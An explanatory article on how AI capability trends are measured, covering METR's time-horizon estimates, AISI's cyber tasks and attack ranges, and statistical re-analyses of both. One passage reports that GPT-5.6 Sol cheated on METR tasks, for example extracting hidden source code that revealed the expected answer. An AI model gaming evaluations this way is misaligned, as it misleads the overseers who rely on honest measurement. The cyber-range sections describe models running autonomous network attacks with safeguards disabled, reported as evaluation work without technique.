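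METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available. The table gives six of the new estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
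| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

All the new estimates in the table fall inside the old intervals, except the one for the November 2023 version of GPT-4. But the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which made the trend steeper. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 5.7 doublings above that of the first GPT-4 on the old suite, and 6.5 doublings above it on the new suite.

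| Trend fitted to models since | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The trend since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the models before 2023. For models since 2024, the new doubling time corresponds to growth of about 17-fold a year instead of tenfold. The two suites cover slightly different sets of models, but METR attributes the change mainly to new tasks with a somewhat different mix of difficulty. METR had added these tasks without a strict rule for which ones belonged in the suite.

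The new suite also gives firmer evidence that progress has sped up. For models since 2023, the 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, well below the long-run figure of 197 days. This interval accounts for uncertainty about tasks and runs but not about models, and METR had only 11 record-setting models on the new suite.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR's first published estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end was more than four times the estimate, compared with less than twice for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

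Testers need tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which a model succeeds half the time to locate that length. A model near saturation passes most of the long tasks, so the fitted curve has to extend beyond the longest tasks to reach 50%, and small changes in the data have large effects on the estimated horizon. Suppose a suite's longest tasks are ten eight-hour tasks, and the slope of the curve is fixed at β = 0.86, as in the earlier example. If the curve passes through the model's success rate on those ten tasks, six successes give a horizon of 13 hours, seven give 21 and eight give 40.

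The new suite, which had more long tasks, brought the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 down to 2.3 times the estimate. But the interval was wide again for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

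METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives this as one reason not to take the figure for Opus 4.6 literally. She works at METR, though, and regards its software benchmarks as among the best. If the estimated times are consistently too long or too short, the horizons of the newest models will be wrong in the same direction, and the bootstrap won't show this error.

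In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current suite. The suite's hardest tasks took people about 30 hours. Extending the suite is expensive. Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and few experienced programmers can set aside a month for it.

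The chart also leaves out some notable releases, because METR doesn't test them all and each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. By May, METR had not published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A trend line through the best tested models can therefore miss a more capable model that is already available.

### The November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper evaluates public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended.

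The exponential growth continued on tasks that a program can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information in reporting that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This agrees fairly well with the January estimates. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes in late November 2025, a doubling every 3.6 months gives 40 hours by about October 2026.

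It is harder to say whether 3.6 months represents a further acceleration. It is about 110 days, which is between January's estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Starting a fit a year earlier can easily make the doubling time a month longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. That matches the later estimates for models since 2023, but the original paper's headline figure was seven months. The seven-month figure is a six-year average, while the November figure is a recent rate, so the two are not directly comparable.

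Re-analyses by other people also suggest that the doubling time is more robust than the horizons used to estimate it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether a tenfold increase in horizon means the same thing at every length.

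Models did worse on work that requires judgement. They fell short of human performance when scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers rated. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider any of these evaluations useful. The same report says that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two statements are hard to reconcile, but the ratings imply that models improved over the year from a low starting point.

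Kwa and colleagues had looked for a similar weakness in the first paper. They scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as having to use a limited resource or deal with a changing environment. Each additional kind lowered success rates by about eight percentage points, after allowing for task length. But progress was no slower on the messier tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both messier and tidier tasks.

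That finding covers only a narrow range of tasks. They averaged 3.2 on the 16-point scale and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Designing a useful evaluation is probably closer to writing a paper than to most of the tasks in the suite. The November results are therefore compatible with the earlier finding, but they make it risky to assume that the software trend applies to research as a whole. OpenAI reported a similar gap the same week, according to Newsroom America, with its models doing worse on real tasks set by employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

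Ratings such as "borderline above the bar" also can't supply a doubling time, because they rank results without measuring how far apart they are. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on work that is hard to check to remain difficult to establish. METR looked for more direct evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI speeds up research inside the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

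### What METR's researchers defend

About nine months after publication, one of the paper's main authors wrote METR's note on limitations, the most direct account of how far to trust the chart. He stands by the slope of the long-run trend, one doubling every six to seven months, and by its simple extrapolation to a one-month horizon in about 2030. In his view, these were the paper's most important numbers, and the horizon of any particular model was never meant to be exact.

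His main reason is that the data span such an enormous range that it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. A rough calculation from two models supports this. About 74 months passed between GPT-2 in February 2019 and o3 in April 2025. If GPT-2's horizon was half a second, o3's 110 minutes represents 13.7 doublings, or one every 5.4 months. If it was three seconds, there were 11.1 doublings, or one every 6.7 months. A sixfold error in the starting point therefore changes the doubling time by about a quarter at most, and including the other models on the chart reduces the effect further.

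The same calculation for two recent models gives a very different result. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a horizon of 214 minutes on the new suite, and Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, has a horizon of about 12 hours, which implies a doubling every 3.4 months. The doubling time would be ten and a half months at the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 and six weeks at the upper end. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, since a sample of easy tasks would raise both models' horizons. Even so, two neighbouring points near saturation can't establish a rate of progress.

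The author therefore puts little weight on exact horizons. He wrote that he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half. He sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. He also reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's concern that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of the longer tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

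He also rejects horizons at very high success rates. He estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, because a model that fails one task in a hundred still has a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row. The tasks would also need almost perfect scoring. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. The chart therefore can't show when models will be reliable enough for work in which mistakes have serious consequences.

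He also does not think a horizon measured on software carries over to other work. When METR applied the method to other domains, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR reports similar exponential growth across the domains it examined, so the growth rate may generalise better than the length of the horizon.

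Longer tasks alone won't be enough to measure horizons of months or years, because people who spend months on a project usually work with others and get feedback along the way. METR's suite contained no task with repeated human interaction when he wrote the note. A three-year horizon could mean that a model can do a three-year project alone, or with the help an employee would normally get from a manager. Models could reach these two horizons at very different dates, and METR's definition of time horizon doesn't specify which one a forecast is about.

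## Repeated tests of successive models: the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks

METR began to run out of long tasks in 2026, even with a suite of 228 tasks. AISI had the same problem in cybersecurity, with far fewer tasks. By spring 2026, its estimates for the best models depended on six long tasks, and its most realistic tests consisted of about ten attempts at each of two simulated networks.

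### Short tasks and simulated networks

AISI's "narrow" suite consists of self-contained problems. In each one, a model must find and exploit a security weakness in a system, and a program can check whether it succeeded. The full suite has 96 tasks, but AISI uses only 70 of them for comparisons with older models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists 18 of the 70 as suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 as apprentice level, 19 as practitioner level and 8 as expert level, meaning ten or more years of experience.

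AISI converts the results into time horizons in much the same way as METR. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, describes the method and the latest trend. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI focuses on the 80% time horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Every model gets a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI knows that this limit is low and understates what models can do, but without it the best models pass too many tasks for anyone to calculate their horizons. The capped horizon therefore partly measures how efficiently a model uses tokens. A model that learns to solve the same problems with fewer tokens will get a longer horizon, even if it can't solve any new ones. GPT-5.5 passed five of the six longest tasks on every attempt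 under the cap, but passed the sixth every time only when AISI removed the cap.

AISI's other tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" focuses on computer systems that control industrial equipment. Both start after the attacker has gained initial access, and nobody defends either network. Models usually get about ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. AISI doesn't use the ranges to calculate time horizons because it had only two.

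### From eight months to under five

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a November 2025 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. At a 50% success rate, that length had grown from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. AISI described eight months as an upper bound, so the true doubling time could have been shorter. In February 2026, its internal estimate was 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold growth a year, compared with less than threefold at the earlier rate. AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both performed well above both trends.

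The two estimates cover different periods, so the gap between them doesn't mean that progress sped up by 70% between November and February. The November estimate describes growth since early 2023, while the February one covers only the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. On METR's new suite, starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2023 shortened the doubling time by about a third. The figures for how long tasks take humans may also have contributed, since the November estimate relied entirely on experts' guesses. The change from a 50% to an 80% success rate probably didn't, because in November AISI found a doubling time of eight months at both rates.

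A later starting date is reasonable if reasoning models began a new phase. But it leaves fewer models to fit, and AISI fits its curve only to the most capable model at each date. AISI calls the exponential an imperfect model and warns against using it as a prediction. It also says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

### Leaving out one model at a time

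With so few models, one unusual release could produce most of a trend. AISI checked for this by refitting the curve without each model in turn. The doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the February estimate didn't depend on any single model.

The estimate was stable and looked precise, but it was a poor guide to the next two models. Growing from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, which is 20 months at the fast end of the range, 25 at the slow end, and 39 at the November rate. Mythos Preview was announced about six months after Sonnet 4.5's release, and it passed all six of the suite's tasks lasting eight hours or more, on every attempt. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the surprise, because AISI doesn't count Sonnet 4.5 among the leading cyber models of its time.

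Leaving out one model at a time tests only how much the estimate depends on the models already in it. The resulting range of 4.1 to 5.0 months isn't a confidence interval, and it wasn't meant to cover a change in the pace of progress. The check also can't detect errors that affect every model, such as an unrepresentative set of tasks or wrong figures for how long the tasks take people.

The tasks are the weaker part of the evidence. AISI notes that the longest horizons rest on those same six tasks, for which it has only a few human timings. Even if the six were a random sample of long security work, a model that passed all of them would have a lower confidence limit of only 54% on its true success rate, below the 80% that defines the horizon. It would have to pass 17 out of 17 to raise that limit above 80%.

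The fitted curve avoids this problem by combining the long tasks with all the shorter ones. But the suite's longest task takes 12 hours, and the best models still pass nearly everything at that length, so AISI can't measure how quickly their reliability falls on longer tasks. As a result, its bootstrap intervals for these two models extend very far upwards. The results are good evidence that both models beat the earlier trend on this suite, but weak evidence of how much they beat it by.

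### Steps and completions

The ranges are closer to real attacks, but the sample of tasks is even smaller. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

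Ten attempts per model are too few to tell these two models apart by full completions alone. If they were equally good, there would be a 21% chance of a split at least as uneven as three to zero. The average number of steps completed gives more information, because every attempt adds a number between 0 and 32 instead of a yes or no. It also shows progress long before any model finishes. Small gains in reliability at each step add up to a large gain over a long chain, so a chart of completions would show zero for one model after another and then a sudden jump, even if the models had been getting steadily further.

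But most of Mythos Preview's six-step lead over Opus 4.6 in average steps came from its three complete attempts. Those account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven attempts averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6. Leaving out a model's best attempts is unfair to it, but the average is still less independent of the completion count than it seems.

The steps aren't equal units either. A model may get through several easy ones quickly and then use tens of millions of tokens on a single hard one. In AISI's July tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that the step count doesn't show whether a stalled model lacks the security skill for that step or can't keep a long plan going. Going from 16 steps to 22 is therefore progress, but not necessarily twice as much as going from 16 to 19.

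The same tests show how much results can differ between the two kinds of evaluation. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a model released four months earlier, but on The Last Ones it matched only one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges.

Another problem with comparisons to older models on The Last Ones is that the models didn't all get the same number of attempts or tokens. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens. Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5 had 15 attempts with up to 10 million, but only five with up to 100 million. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never got more than 10 million. AISI discloses all this, and every model can be compared at 10 million tokens. At 100 million, some lines average only five attempts and the oldest models are missing. The chart's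 shaded bands run from the worst attempt to the best, so they tend to widen with more attempts, whereas a confidence interval would narrow.

### A new checkpoint of the same model

Developers often keep training a model after outsiders have tested it. After the April report, AISI received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

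| Model | Reported | Finished The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |

With ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. Cooling Tower provides some further evidence, because the first checkpoint couldn't finish that range, although it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part and not in the industrial systems the range was meant to test. Together, the results make it likely that the newer checkpoint is better, but they don't show that it is twice as good.

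AISI concludes that capability can jump notably without a new model release. This complicates trend charts, which usually plot each model once, at its release date. If the newer checkpoint's score replaces the older one's, the chart shows an ability in April that AISI measured only in May. If the chart includes both scores, the same model name appears twice, with a gap as large as that between many successive models. Forecasters should at least check which checkpoint produced each score.

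GPT-5.5's result also rose slightly, from two of ten in AISI's earlier count, as reported by gentic.news, to three of ten in May. According to the same article, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert-level short tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. But AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview in April. GPT-5.5's 2.8-point lead is smaller than the 4.4-point difference between Mythos Preview's two scores, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better at these tasks.

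### Zero Energy

In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy for the best models, making it hard to tell those models apart or measure trends. It then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no route planted by its designers for models to find. Security experts reviewed its design.

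AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the first results on December 1. Both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

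Twelve runs are enough to detect a difference this large. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had been run only three times and failed each time, chance would be a very unlikely explanation (p = 0.002). For GPT-6.2 Astra, the exact method gives a lower bound of 74% on the true success rate on this network. But all the runs were on a single task, so they can't show how much the result would vary between well-protected networks.

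GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are also harder to interpret than the successes. Thesis9 reports AISI's comment that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Zero successes could mean GPT-5.6 Sol lacked the ability, or that it was close and the test stopped too soon. A measure of partial progress, like the steps in The Last Ones, would help distinguish these two cases.

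A misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to the company's internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but in effect they started with an attacker's foothold. This weakens the claim that the models could break in from outside. It affects the comparison between models less, provided that all three had the same advantage. It also makes Zero Energy more like the earlier ranges, which were designed to begin after initial access. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, so that it can score breaking in and moving around inside as different abilities.

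Other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, a sensible choice for measuring ability, since a refusal would count as a failure. The network had automated protection but no security staff watching it. Zorz (2026) adds in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that one protective feature was off for technical reasons and that the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, which meant fewer ways in but less to search.

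Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guiding the agent could all have improved the results, so AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That description fits what the models could do on Zero Energy, but it fits attacks on real companies less well, because AISI didn't test whether the models could avoid detection or cope with defenders who respond.

News coverage focused on the fastest run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) led with its time of 5 hours 18 minutes and cost of about $50, but also gave the medians, which are much more useful for comparing models. GPT-6.2 Astra's medians were 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. When two models both succeed every time, time and cost are the main measures left for comparing them. They are imperfect measures of ability, because developers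 can also reduce them with faster hardware or lower prices.

Zero Energy and The Last Ones have no common scale, which is the main difficulty in extrapolating from these results. AISI says Zero Energy is significantly harder but can't quantify the difference. Moving from six successes in ten on one range to twelve in twelve on another therefore doesn't give a rate of progress. Nor does moving from zero to 100% on Zero Energy, since no model scored in between. Running the April and May models on the new range would supply some of the missing points. So would testing other developers' models, which AISI intends to do.

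AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer. That mistake is informative because the people who built the range had good reason to know how hard it was. It also shows how difficult it has become to build a test that stays hard for new models. If horizons double every 4.7 months, they more than double in the five months it takes to build a range.

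### The agreement with METR

In May, AISI pointed out that its doubling time of 4.7 months was close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's data. For that calculation, it used METR's 80% time horizons for the leading models since o1-preview, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024.

This is partly independent confirmation, because the two organisations wrote different tasks, timed different people and ran the models separately. If AISI's suite happened to contain a few tasks that suited the newest models unusually well, METR's probably wouldn't, so the agreement makes it less likely that either trend is an accident of task selection.

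The two trends share other sources of error. AISI and METR tested mostly the same models, so an unusual run of releases would distort both trends in the same direction. AISI also adopted METR's method, including measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. Both suites consist of well-defined tasks that a program can score, and METR's includes some cybersecurity tasks. If developers have been training their models mainly on checkable work, both trends will show faster progress than models are making on other work, and comparing the two won't reveal this.

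Agreement was also fairly easy to find, because each doubling time could be chosen from a range. METR's depends on the first year included, and AISI's fell sharply between two estimates. Two figures near four and a half months are still good evidence that horizons were doubling every few months, but they do little to show that the doubling time was 4.7 months rather than, say, 3.5 or 6.

METR's curve also doesn't confirm the jump that AISI saw in April. When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's data, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. One extra model rarely changes a fitted slope by much, and METR's suite was close to saturation by then. The jump may have been specific to cybersecurity, or METR's suite may have been too easy to show it.

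METR's curve became an even weaker check with later models. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the model's horizon estimate depended heavily on how attempts to cheat were counted. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected such behaviour more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR therefore has no firm horizon for the last model before AISI's latest jump, since that model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

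## Re-analyses of the METR data

METR publishes the results of its runs, so others can refit the time horizons under different assumptions. The re-analyses agree much more closely on how fast horizons are growing than on how long any particular horizon is.

This is partly because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. But several of the errors below affect old and new models differently, because the newest models' horizons are close to the length of the longest tasks in METR's suite, where the estimates depend most on assumptions.

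### One model, several horizons

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis. Its fitting program had used regularisation that penalised steep curves, which made every model's success curve slightly too shallow. The shallow curves overstated the 50% horizons of strong models and understated those of weak ones. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which probably explains why both 14.5 hours and 12 hours appear in accounts of Claude Opus 4.6.

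The statistician Alexander Barry then examined other modelling choices in a note for METR. Barry focused on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, and tried eleven alternatives to METR's curve. Some allowed for a small chance of failure on even the easiest task, one gave every model the same slope, and others, such as a rolling average, assumed no particular shape. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 between reasonable methods, and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. Other models' horizons generally varied less.

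The easiest tasks cause much of this variation. Barry altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

The slopes of the two fitted curves show why. The curve fitted to the real record has an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope of β ≈ 0.6 in METR's formula and about one failure in 50 attempts at a one-minute task. The curve fitted to the altered record has an 80% horizon of just over two hours, which implies β ≈ 0.95 and only one failure in 400. METR's fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong, so a few failures on easy tasks rule out the steeper curve. The curves cross at about five and a half hours, where both predict 61% success. The steeper curve then falls to 50%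 at 9 hours and the shallower one at 12.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique from April 2026, reports that Opus 4.6 passed 98% of the time on tasks of up to four minutes. Results on such short tasks should reveal almost nothing about whether a model can do a day's work, but in this fit they move its horizon by hours. Because the fitted curve is rigid, doing better on very hard tasks can also lower a model's 80% horizon, as METR points out in its January note on limitations.

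Barry compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the model's results on it. The version with a single slope for all models predicted best, which suggests that the suite is too small to estimate a separate slope for each model.

Removing the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, had an even larger effect on Opus 4.6. It cut the model's 50% horizon by 40%, whereas it usually changed a model's horizon by no more than 10%. Almost all of the fall came from a few RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.5 had passed between none and half of its runs and Opus 4.6 passed nearly all. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems, so Barry suspects that the fall mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the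 estimate.

The human times are another source of error. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest probably include many whose length METR overestimated, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. To correct for this, Barry added random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error.

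| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected fit | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| Correction for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

The noise correction is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much error as the data already contain, the effect on the horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase. Barry couldn't rule out a true correction of zero, or one as large as 60%. A simpler check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

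METR responds to worries about these choices by pointing out that the results generally stay inside its published confidence intervals. This is true but not very reassuring for Opus 4.6, because its interval is so wide. Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of the modelling decisions.

### What the corrections do to the slope

Most of Barry's alternatives lower the horizons of the newest models, and the noise correction makes little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. This flattens the trend somewhat, by an amount that depends on the period.

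A rough calculation with two models at a time shows that the noise correction hardly changes the doubling time over three years but is enough to remove any sign of acceleration in the last six months. The first GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.6 came out 35 months later. If Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, the doubling time over that period is 4.6 months. With the noise-corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, it is 5.0 months. Starting instead from GPT-5, which came out only six months before Opus 4.6, the same correction raises the doubling time from 3.4 months to 5.5.

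ErnestScribbler reached a similar conclusion in November 2026 by including uncertainty about how long humans take on the tasks when calculating the trend. The horizons changed much more than the doubling time, which always changed by less than 10%. If METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of 131 days, that error would shift forecast dates by about five months.

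Accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. This increase is about as large as the reduction from Barry's noise correction for Opus 4.6, so it isn't clear that METR's horizons are too long overall.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test one bias that would affect the slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easier ones. Horizons would then be growing faster than the chart shows. Checking this requires data on who attempted each task, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR to release it.

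These checks all reuse METR's tasks, and the slope is less stable when the tasks change. When METR moved to a new task suite in January, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell by about a fifth, more than twice the largest shift in ErnestScribbler's analysis. METR notes that the new estimate of 131 days is within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, though only just.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

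METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI system by the same amount. In October 2026, Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function f:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log t)

Here α is the ability of the AI system, and f converts a task's length for humans into its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian used a monotone spline for f, which is a smooth curve made of joined pieces. The curve can bend but never goes down. All 26 systems share the same f, so data from each system help estimate its shape.

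METR had acknowledged in its January note that a spline would be better than the two-parameter curve, but it wanted a method that people could easily understand. When Barry later gave each model its own spline, the predictions were no better than those of the simple logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian think sharing one spline across models probably made the difference.

Their second version also gives each task its own difficulty, because two tasks that take people the same time can be very different for an AI system. Tasks from the same family share part of this difference. This version also accounts for a system's repeated runs on one task having similar results. In 83% of cases, all of a system's runs on a task had the same result, whereas the simpler model would have predicted about 60% if the runs were independent.

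The fitted f is close to a straight line for most task lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are on average hardly any more difficult for AI systems. A small gain in ability can therefore move a model's horizon across most of that range. If, for illustration, difficulty rose a third as fast there as elsewhere, an improvement that doubles a two-hour horizon would multiply a three-minute horizon by eight.

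Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Leading models crossed the flat stretch roughly between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so part of the apparent progress in those two years may reflect the tasks' lengths more than the models' abilities.

To check that the bend was not just a product of a more flexible curve, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from a model fitted to the other four. Both of their versions scored better than the logistic curve on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these systems' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual systems, though, the improvement was too small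 to distinguish from chance. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest systems, so the analysis does little to settle the dispute over Opus 4.6.

Nguyen and Fithian also say they don't challenge the exponential trend, and their model doesn't use release dates. When they rescaled their ability estimates to match METR's horizons, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of how AI ability has grown on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. In an earlier note, Barry called human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for a model.

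METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so nobody knows the shape of f beyond that. If difficulty hardly increases between a week's work and a month's, a small improvement in models could take the horizon from one to the other. If it increases steeply, the horizon could stall while models continue to improve at the same rate. Forecasters who extend the trend in a straight line assume that neither will happen.

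### Whether the method produces the trend

*How to game the METR plot*, the critique that raised the "14 samples" objection, also argued that METR's method produces an exponential trend almost automatically. It calculated horizons using only each model's overall accuracy and the lengths of the tasks, with β fixed at 0.7. The trend was still exponential, even though this calculation ignored which tasks each model had passed.

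A METR researcher replied that the logistic curve was not responsible. Fitting a crude straight line to each model's results also gave exponential growth, though with huge error bars. Another reader estimated success rates separately at each task length and found a similar trend with somewhat wider intervals. The critique's author then accepted that the choice of curve probably didn't matter.

The METR researcher attributed the trend to two facts. The lengths of METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and models' raw scores have risen at a fairly steady rate. Each gain of a few points in accuracy therefore multiplies the horizon. On the old suite, o3 scored 66%, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. The nine-point difference between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to a threefold increase in horizon.

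One reader doubted that Opus 4.5 was close to three times as capable as o3, or that a programmer who scored 75% would be three times as good as one who scored 65%. The objection concerns what the measured slope means, not whether it is accurate. METR measures only the length of the tasks that a model can do, and tripling that length is not the same as tripling the model's usefulness.

The "14 samples" objection applies mainly to the horizon estimates for individual models. A shortage of tasks at one length has much less effect on the slope of a six-year trend.

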